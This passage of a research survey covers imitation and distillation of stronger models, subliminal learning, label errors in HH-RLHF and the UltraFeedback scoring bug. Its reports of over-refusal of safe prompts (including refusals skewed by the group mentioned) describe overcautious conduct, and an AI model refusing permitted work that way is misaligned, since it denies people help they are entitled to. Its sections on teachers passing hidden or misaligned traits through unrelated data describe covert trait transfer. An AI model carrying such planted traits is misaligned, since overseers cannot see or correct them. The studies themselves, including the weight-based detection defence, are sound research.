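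| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

The last row shows the result of an experiment in narrow imitation. The researchers gave ChatGPT a few example questions with short answers and had it write 6,000 more of the same kind. Training LLaMA 13B on these examples closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT, although the dataset was far smaller than the broad one.

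Format may explain part of the difference between the two datasets. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, which favours a model trained to reply in a few words over one trained to chat. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The copies may therefore have lost less knowledge than the table suggests, but there is no sign that they gained any from the broad data.

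They did gain ChatGPT's style. The researchers compared LLaMA's responses with ChatGPT's before and after imitation, and used a second set of ChatGPT responses to estimate how close a perfect copy would come:

| Measure of style | No imitation | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
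| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

This explains why the crowdworkers were so impressed. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy answer a question about how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both begin with an overview, list the differences and finish with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the copy's is completely wrong, but only someone who knows the subject or takes the time to look it up would notice. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers', which is a reason for caution about datasets such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preference labels.

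Imitation also made the models less toxic. ChatGPT often declines questionable requests, and the copies learned to decline in a similar way, although the researchers had not set out to teach this. For a developer with a strong base model, copying such behaviour costs less than writing safety examples by hand.

### How a confident teacher can train a student to guess

Even a stronger model's correct answers may make a weaker model less truthful. Suppose an imitation dataset includes a question about who founded a small company. The teacher gives the correct name without hedging, but the student never learned it in pretraining. Fine-tuning makes that name a more probable answer to that question, which doesn't help with other companies. But the student can generalize the practice of answering such questions with a name and no sign of doubt. It may therefore make up a founder when asked about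 another small company, even if the teacher would have answered correctly.

Gudibande and colleagues took this argument from John Schulman and others but did not test it. The best support comes from Gekhman and colleagues, whose model gave far fewer wrong answers after it was trained to respond "I don't know" to questions it could not answer. So whether a training answer encourages guessing depends on what the student model already knows, and you can't determine that by checking the answer alone.

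### What reasoning traces changed

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating proprietary models. Imitation has since worked much better for mathematics and code than this suggests. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a Qwen model's AIME 2024 score by training it on a thousand traces from a Gemini model, and Chandra and colleagues found that small models learned short Python tasks better from a larger model's correct solutions than from people's.

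These results conflict less than they appear to. Training on worked solutions to mathematics problems is narrow imitation, which also worked in 2023. The base models are far stronger than LLaMA 13B. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model on the same examples, they found that the strength of the base model matters a great deal. Reasoning traces also contain the steps that lead to the answer, whereas a factual answer contains nothing that helps a student model work out a different fact.

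Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skill from knowledge in a controlled experiment. On-policy distillation is a newer way of learning from a teacher, now common in training models such as Gemini and Qwen. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's for the same token. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes.

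Tang and Yang represented facts with 25 tables of random digits, which a model can only memorize, and skill with calculations that look up several entries and combine the results. The student models already knew 20 of the tables and could follow a simple chain of lookups, but could not do calculations with separate branches. After learning from a teacher that could handle branches, they solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. After learning from a teacher that knew the other five tables, they correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those tables. (The 79.1% and 13.1% figures are averages over four models.) Similarly, on real tests, scores in competition mathematics rose by 6.5 points, but recall of recent facts did not improve.

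The loss function explains much of the difference. If π(v) is the student's probability for token v and T(v) is the teacher's, there are two common ways to measure how far apart they are:

reverse divergence: Σᵥ π(v) log[π(v)/T(v)]

forward divergence: Σᵥ T(v) log[T(v)/π(v)]

On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's own probability. If the student hasn't learned a fact, it gives the correct token a very low probability, so that token receives little weight. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.999. The gradient on the student's score for the right token is then about 70 times as large with the forward divergence as with the reverse. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward divergence, much of the missing factual transfer returned.

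SFT on a teacher's answers also minimizes the forward divergence, on average, so it can pass on facts, but only those in the data. A skill, however, carries over to new problems. This fits the 2023 results, since even 150 million tokens of conversation would cover few of the facts in a general test.

Sources disagree about how much training on stronger models' outputs has helped Chinese AI models catch up with American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese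 models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments above make it plausible that distillation contributed a good deal to reasoning and code, but they don't show whether it was the main reason the gap narrowed.

### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Developers usually guard against a teacher's mistakes by keeping only its correct answers. This works well in mathematics and code, where a program can compare the final answer with a reference or run tests, although some of the discarded solutions may be useful. Filtering is less reliable for facts in open-ended answers, because checking them usually requires a judge model, which may make the same mistakes as the teacher. It does little about inherited refusals. A refusal to answer a medical question contains no false statement,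 and whether it is sensible or overcautious depends on what the developer wants.

Even in mathematics, a filter can pass examples that do serious damage. When a teacher cannot solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same 935 problems with and without the answer. They kept only traces with correct final answers and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The results below are percentages of correct answers:

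| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, and training on the second set made it much worse, although every training answer was right. The traces in that set often give the answer near the beginning and then justify it. A model solving a new problem has no answer to justify. The student trained on this set failed to finish within the token limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. The loss was largest on hard problems. There was a similar effect on code, but no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

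The instruction given to the teacher model did more harm than showing it the answer. When Lee and colleagues still showed the answer but told the teacher to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500. Other, more neutral instructions raised the score to about 94%. Removing the traces that state the answer early also helped but did not undo all the harm. Developers can check for this fault automatically, but they have to examine the steps of a trace as well as its ending.

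### Traits carried by unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way.

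A short calculation shows why this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

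Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This is never negative, so training on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input. A step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's may also make its responses about owls more like the teacher's. The argument holds only for small changes from a shared starting point, and it does not establish how strong the effect will be.

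Gisler and colleagues tested data that a correctness filter would accept. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A judge model rejected any unfaithful paraphrases. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on its paraphrases became 19 points more likely to choose dolphins than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles, about 2 to 4 points for three other animals, and not statistically significant for owls. The effect for dolphins was about as strong when the teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins.

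Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found the same kind of transfer through GSM8K solutions and Python code, both common in instruction data. Students often picked up a neighbouring trait instead of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of the cases they measured, some other trait increased more than the teacher's, so a test for only the teacher's trait can miss the change.

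The effect can also persist through several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, training each fresh copy only on numbers generated by the previous one. Owls appeared in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them. Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain may transmit the preference less well.

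### How serious the hidden transfer is

There is good reason to doubt that subliminal learning matters much in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for corrections of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models also stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the system prompt, although the models' internal activity was still shifted toward the original teachers, which favored owls.

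Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute the first of these claims in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. They also found a much weaker effect between models that did not share starting weights or even an architecture. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35 points. When they had different architectures, 14% of students did, and the median gain was 2.5 points.

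Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models. In the larger OLMo models, 5% to 36% remained, so the rest must depend on something subtler, such as which numbers follow one another.

Hidden traits are probably a minor concern for a dataset like Alpaca, because its teacher came from OpenAI and most of the models trained on it came from other families. Wrong answers and invented details are likely to matter more. The risk from hidden traits is greater when a company trains new models on the outputs of its own earlier ones, because the two may share a base model.

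Such a company would need a check that does not depend on reading the data, and preferably one that works without knowing the trait in advance. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose one that looks at the changes in a model's weights. A single teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets, the suspected trait lies in the direction

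û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the datasets disagree. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally in every dataset, whereas skills should differ from task to task. Amplifying the change along û makes the model express the trait in unrelated answers, where a person can recognize it, and removing the change suppresses the trait. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method revealed hidden animal preferences and removed them with almost no loss of task performance. It always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to judge whether the behaviour it reveals is a fault.

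## How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong

Most preference comparisons have no reference answer to check against, so researchers have had to estimate how many labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworkers' comparisons, are wrong. The estimates range from about 15% to 39%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### What 63% agreement implies

The earliest figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who collected the data and found that their crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic researchers about 63% of the time. To select workers, they looked at the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were rather than on the quality of their labels. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also be good at telling which response was better.

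Coin tosses would give 50% agreement, so 63% looks alarming, but it is compatible with very different error rates. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels were wrong. If both groups made mistakes independently at the same rate ε, they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.63

This gives an ε of about 25%, but the same agreement rate could occur without any mistakes. If 74% of the pairs were too close to call, the two groups would agree on the other 26% and, by chance, on half of the close ones, for a total of 63%.

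Low agreement is not peculiar to HH-RLHF either. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%, so some of the disagreement probably came from how people weighed one against the other. (Whether such disagreement is an error at all is a separate dispute.)

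### A vote among ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for individual labels that seemed wrong. They trained ten Llama 2 7B reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, each in a different random order, then averaged the ten reward margins for each comparison.

About 25% of the training comparisons had a negative average, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label. One comparison about how to study for a test averaged −5.86, which in the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.3%. At the other extreme, a comparison averaged 9.16 when the user requested a singer's home address and the chosen response refused while the rejected one supplied an address. A pair in which both responses asked what kind of running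 programme the user wanted averaged 0.003.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a held-out validation set and sorted the comparisons by average margin. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16.4% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest margins, 54.4% of a group near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. A very low margin is therefore a good sign that GPT-4 would reverse the label, but many of the comparisons in the suspect 25% have margins just below zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the label about half the time. They also report that people agreed with GPT-4 91% of the time, but those people were judging the outputs of trained models, not the labels in HH-RLHF.

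A negative margin can also occur without a mistake. The better response sometimes loses under the Bradley-Terry model, so careful annotators judging close pairs could produce about as many negative margins as appeared with the ten models.

The researchers then split the training data into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups turned them into useful training data. These results are less independent evidence of wrong labels than they seem, because the two lowest groups consist of the comparisons that contradict the general pattern. A model trained only on those would learn the reverse of the pattern even if every label were a sincere minority view.

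Leaving out the suspect comparisons also helped. The researchers trained on the comparisons with the highest margins and gradually added ones with lower margins. Validation accuracy did not fall during training as long as they included no suspect labels. When they started from the lowest margins instead, they needed a large amount of good data to overcome the damage.

A third option is to soften a suspect label, treating it as right with probability 1 − α instead of certainly right. If m is the reward margin, the loss becomes

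−(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m)

For the lowest tenth of the data, softening or reversing its labels reduced the harm. On the full dataset, ordinary training gave higher accuracy on the original validation labels, but the reward models trained with reversed or softened labels gave steadier and generally better results on GPT-4's labels and on the comparisons where both sets of labels agreed. Language models trained with the corrected reward models were clearly less harmful than one trained with the ordinary reward model, but only slightly more helpful. GPT-4 also judged this comparison, using 100 prompts of each kind.

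### Labels that similar comparisons contradict

A team at Google built an audit that does not require training a reward model first. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors to a joint result. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a conversation with its two responses and measured the probability of the label the crowdworker had chosen. Then they measured it again after showing the model a similar comparison with its label. For comparison i and neighbour j, the change is

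Δᵢⱼ = log P(labelᵢ | comparison j and its label, comparison i) − log P(labelᵢ | comparison i)

They averaged this change over the 15 most similar comparisons to get eᵢ, and expressed the result relative to its surroundings:

Aᵢ = (eᵢ − mean of e nearby) / (standard deviation of e nearby)

A label is suspicious if its value of A is very low or very high. A very low value means that similar examples made the recorded label much less likely. For comparisons with low values, the average log-probability fell from about −1.8 to −3.27, which corresponds to a drop in probability from roughly 17% to 4%. A very high value usually means that the model gave the label a very low probability at first (about 2.5%) and the examples only partly raised it.

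Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most extreme of the 160,800 training comparisons. They paired each one with the neighbour that had lowered its label's probability the most, and sent the pair to a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the judge to report a contradiction only if at least one label was objectively wrong, and not to report toss-ups.

In one test set case, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one advises against driving drunk and offers to call an Uber. In the paired comparison, a user asks for help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the crowdworker correctly chose the refusal. Gemini concluded that the first label was wrong.

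Gemini found a contradiction in 41% of the training pairs and attributed it to the flagged comparison in 32.4% of all the pairs. It found errors in 14.9% of comparisons drawn at random, so flagging roughly doubled the chance of finding one. The estimate for the whole dataset is the 14.9% from the random sample. Two smaller random samples gave somewhat higher figures, 19.7% for the training set and 18.4% for the test set.

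If 14.9% of the training labels are wrong, that is about 24,000 labels. The search confirmed 3,873 faulty comparisons, including some of the neighbours, so it probably missed about five in six. Ranking comparisons by their loss partway through DPO training put a faulty comparison above a sound one 70.6% of the time, slightly more often than ranking by A did (65.7%). But a developer can compute A before training, in less than ten hours on one A100 processor.

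The audit may also count as wrong some labels that followed the original instructions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged helpfulness in one part of the dataset and harmfulness in the other, but the judge's prompt gives "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example guideline for both parts. An annotator who had to pick the more helpful response might reasonably have preferred a risky answer to a refusal.

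### Three judges and the test set

Errors in a test set do a different kind of harm, because a model loses a point for picking the better response. Song and colleagues used the same method to flag 450 of the 8,552 test comparisons. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, and the flagged comparisons were at fault 31.5% of the time.

The researchers then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found contradictions in 38.4% of them, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%, so replacing Gemini with Claude would have cut the count by about a third. All three models gave the same verdict on 48% of the pairs, not far above the roughly 33% expected by chance if they had judged independently at these rates. All three agreed on only 38 errors.

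Three other models usually agreed when the judges called a label wrong. Qwen3.5-9B (after DPO training on HH-RLHF), Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma3-12B were each asked which response was better. Their answers contradicted 35% to 39% of the labels in the whole test set, 73% to 83% of the labels that Gemini had called wrong, and 87% to 95% of those that all three judges had called wrong. They also contradicted 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, so either Gemini cleared many wrong labels or these models often reject correct ones.

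### Confirmed errors during DPO

To find out how the suspect labels behaved in training, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on the uncorrected data for one pass and recorded the loss on several groups of training comparisons:

| Training comparisons | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 1,200 | Chosen response favoured at step 1,200 | Opposed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 0.68 | 0.54 | 71% | 37.0% |
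| Flagged, cleared by Gemini | 0.70 | 0.62 | 65% | 44.9% |
| Confirmed errors | 0.70 | 0.95 | 41% | 56.7% |

The last column shows how often the change in the model's weights between steps 100 and 600 was in a direction that would raise the loss on a comparison. At step 100 the model had learned little about any group, but over the next 500 steps training pushed it away from the labels on most of the confirmed errors. The rest of the data evidently outweighed these labels, since by step 1,200 the model favoured the rejected response in 59% of the confirmed errors, although it had trained on the opposite label.

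The cleared and confirmed comparisons came from the same flagged pool and began with almost the same loss, so the difference between them must reflect something that Gemini's verdicts captured and the flagging alone did not. But the result shows only that the confirmed labels conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and learns from the other comparisons. Labels that recorded a sincere but unpopular preference would produce the same curves, even though they were not mistakes.

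### Small gains from retraining

Song and colleagues also trained the model from scratch on several versions of the data. In the "repaired" version, they reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 comparisons that Gemini had found faulty but could not fix by reversing the label. The second column of results covers the 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed, scored with the new labels.

| Training data | Original test set | Reversed test labels |
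|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Nearly all flagged comparisons deleted, no judge | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Repaired | 68.96% | 70.42% |
| Repaired, another run | 68.55% | 72.54% |

The largest overall gain is half a percentage point, or about 44 of 8,535 comparisons. This gain is uncertain because the two runs on repaired data differ by almost as much, although they also used different versions of the training software. A better-controlled experiment continued training from a shared checkpoint, with five runs on repaired data and five on uncorrected data. Accuracy on the reversed labels averaged 71.9% with repaired data and 68.3% with uncorrected data, and every run on repaired data beat every run on uncorrected data. On the whole test set with corrected labels, the gap was only 0.15 percentage points.

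One would expect only a small gain from changing 2.4% of the training data, especially if most of the wrong labels remain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would improve if all the errors were fixed. Also, if 18.4% of the test labels are wrong, even a model that always picked the better response would score only about 82%.

### Correct labels on bad responses

A comparison can have the right label and still be poor training data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of two. In only 11.8% did the model respond as a developer would want, by declining for safety reasons or explaining why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or replying with a string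 of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

An annotator who correctly picks the milder of two harmful responses still adds to the 43.7%, so none of this is evidence of flipped labels. The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so the exact percentages depend on their reading, but the gap between "less harmful" and "harmless" is too large for that to explain.

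To see what models learned from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with DPO, choosing ones without much previous safety training. They then counted refusals on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and safe ones that sound dangerous:

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
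| GPT-2 large | All of HH-RLHF | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All of HH-RLHF | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | All of HH-RLHF | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data did make the models refuse more dangerous requests, but some of the responses counted as refusals were apologies for not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the GPT-2 model often apologized in this way. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its responses, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. The GPT-2 model had apparently learned to imitate the failed responses that crowdworkers had preferred to toxic ones.

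Refusal rates also varied by the group mentioned. Among safe prompts that mentioned a group of people, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those with the word "young". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness data, so a model can associate certain groups with harm. Removing every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 such words reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts on XSTest from 33.7% to 23.2%, although Pythia's rose slightly. Correcting flipped labels would not remove this association, because it comes from the choice of prompts.

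### Noise rates for other datasets

The highest estimate for HH-RLHF comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions point to a different one, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
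| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimate that HH-RLHF has more than six times as many bad labels as UltraFeedback may be misleading, because Pan and colleagues seem to have treated every response as a separate example, labelled good if it was chosen and bad if it was rejected. Their 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the number of training comparisons. No classifier could do well on such labels. A decent response that lost to an excellent one would look wrongly rejected, and the harmful responses that Chehbouni and colleagues found among the winners would look wrongly chosen. The 47.77% for SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit discussions, is close to what one would expect if it were almost impossible to tell from a response alone whether it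 had won.

HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF come with ratings of individual responses, which a classifier can predict much more easily. Their low estimated error rates show that the ratings are consistent, but the ratings could still be wrong. If GPT-4 made the same mistake throughout UltraFeedback, the classifier would learn that mistake too.

Careful annotators can miss errors too. Song and colleagues also searched HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, for responses with the top rating of 4 that shared a fault with a similar response rated 0 or 1. Gemini confirmed 18 of 70 flagged pairs, compared with 4 of 70 unflagged ones. In one pair, both responses to a request for studies on road reporting cited sources that appeared to be made up. The response that invented vague statistics was rated 1, and the one that gave plausible titles was rated 4.

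### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from what each method would count as wrong in three common situations:

| Method | A toss-up | The less bad of two bad responses | A mistake most annotators make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with researchers (Bai and colleagues) | About half the time | No | Yes, if the researchers notice it |
| Ten reward models (Wang and colleagues) | About half the time | No | No |
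| Judge model on random comparisons (Song and colleagues) | No, if it follows its instructions | No | Yes, unless it shares the mistake |
| Classifier on single responses (Pan and colleagues) | Often | Often | No |

The judge's figure of 15% to 20% is lower than the others mainly because it is meant to leave out close calls. It is also the nearest to a rate of clear mistakes, but it depends on letting one model decide which human labels are wrong. If the true error rate is ε, and the judge catches a share s of the wrong labels and wrongly condemns a share f of the right ones, the measured rate is

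sε + f(1 − ε)

Suppose the judge flags 60% of wrong labels. If it also flags 10% of right ones, a measured rate of 15% means that 10% of the labels are wrong. If it flags only 2% of right ones, 22% are wrong. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels, so we don't know what share of wrong or right labels the judge flags. Agreement between judges doesn't establish the true error rate, because models trained on similar text may share the same preferences, as the researchers acknowledge.

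The same circularity affects tests of whether corrections help. If GPT-4 or Gemini relabels the test set, a model trained towards similar preferences will score higher whether or not people would agree with the new labels. Song and colleagues' version with nearly all flagged comparisons deleted avoids this problem only in training, since no judge chose its training data. Gemini still supplied the reversed test labels on which it did best. Bai and colleagues' 63% is the only one of these estimates that comes from people judging the same comparisons twice, and it cannot separate mistakes from ties. Most of the evidence is consistent with a rate of clear mistakes between 10% and 25%, with many more comparisons too close for either label to be wrong.

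## The scoring error in UltraFeedback and what correcting it changed

Researchers can only estimate how many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, about 2,000 were plainly wrong, because they gave the top score to responses that had very negative critiques. Two teams trained very similar models, one on labels with this error and the other on labels without it, which provides some evidence of how much the error mattered.

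### How GPT-4 scored the responses

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. GPT-4 then judged every response in two ways.

GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated one quality at a time, using a prompt that contained all four responses and a description of what each rating meant. GPT-4 also critiqued each response separately, giving advice on how to improve it as a teacher would, then an overall score from 1 to 10.

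A developer who wants one chosen and one rejected response can therefore rank the responses by their average rating or by the overall score. (Whether either ranking builds in a choice between helpfulness and safety is the subject of *Helpful or Safe?*)

GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and label each comparison a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time. Random verdicts would agree about 33% of the time.

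### Bad answers with a score of 10

In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, sorted the chosen responses by score and noticed that many of the best-scoring ones were bad. These responses had highly negative critiques but an overall score of 10.

dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, a bug report on Argilla's GitHub page, explained that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones. dvsrepo had read a few hundred of the responses with a 10, and according to the critiques most were useless. Since the critiques were right about the responses, the fault was probably in how the scores were recorded or processed, not in GPT-4's judgment. dvsrepo did not know which step had gone wrong, but suggested dividing the faulty scores by ten.

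To count the errors, another contributor ran a sentiment classifier on the critique of each prompt's best-scoring response. About 1,800 of these responses had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. Among the 9,964 prompts whose best response scored 9 or more, the correlation between score and sentiment was −0.60, so higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques. The classifier also missed some errors. For example, it rated as 99% positive a complaint that the model had produced no output when asked to act as a customer service chatbot for Wells Fargo. Argilla first estimated that there were about 2,000 errors.

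The error affects only 3% of the prompts, but it is systematic. If a developer uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, a response with a false 10 is almost always selected, so some of the worst responses in the dataset become examples of what the model should do.

Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and to the team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The team had just trained a model on the data. While working on a corrected version of the dataset, Argilla instead ranked the responses by their average ratings, which the error had not affected.

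### Zephyr and Notus

The Hugging Face model was Zephyr-7B-beta. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, using the best-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one.

Argilla trained Notus-7B by applying the same DPO recipe to the same fine-tuned model, using its own version of the comparisons. In that version, the chosen response was different for about half of the prompts.

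Argilla says that Zephyr's data used the overall score from the critiques to pick the chosen responses. This is probably right, because Argilla found the false 10s among the chosen responses in Zephyr's training data. Tunstall and colleagues instead describe the chosen response as the one with the highest mean score, which sounds like an average of the ratings.

| | Zephyr-7B-beta | Notus-7B |
|---|---|---|
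| Score used to pick the chosen response | Overall score | Average rating |
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MMLU | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 62.0% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K | 12.7% | 15.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 57.5% | 54.4% |

The two models score almost the same on both chat tests. Notus leads on AlpacaEval by about seven of the 805 questions, which is less than the standard error of Zephyr's score (1.03 percentage points). Zephyr leads on MT-Bench by about 6 points out of a possible 1,600.

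Notus scored 2 to 3 points higher on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, possibly because of the new labels. But the comparison has only one model on each side, so the gap could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

### Why so large a change made so little difference

Most of the changes came from switching to a different score, not from correcting the error. If the chosen response changed for about 32,000 prompts and 2,000 of those had a false 10, the bug caused only about 6% of the changes. In many of the other cases, both choices were probably reasonable. For example, one response might have a higher average rating than another (4.5 against 4.25) but a lower overall score (7 against 8).

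Pairs with scores this close seem to be common. Four responses per prompt make 383,802 possible pairs, but Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on only 340,025 of them, presumably because the other 11% were exact ties. Near-ties must be even more common.

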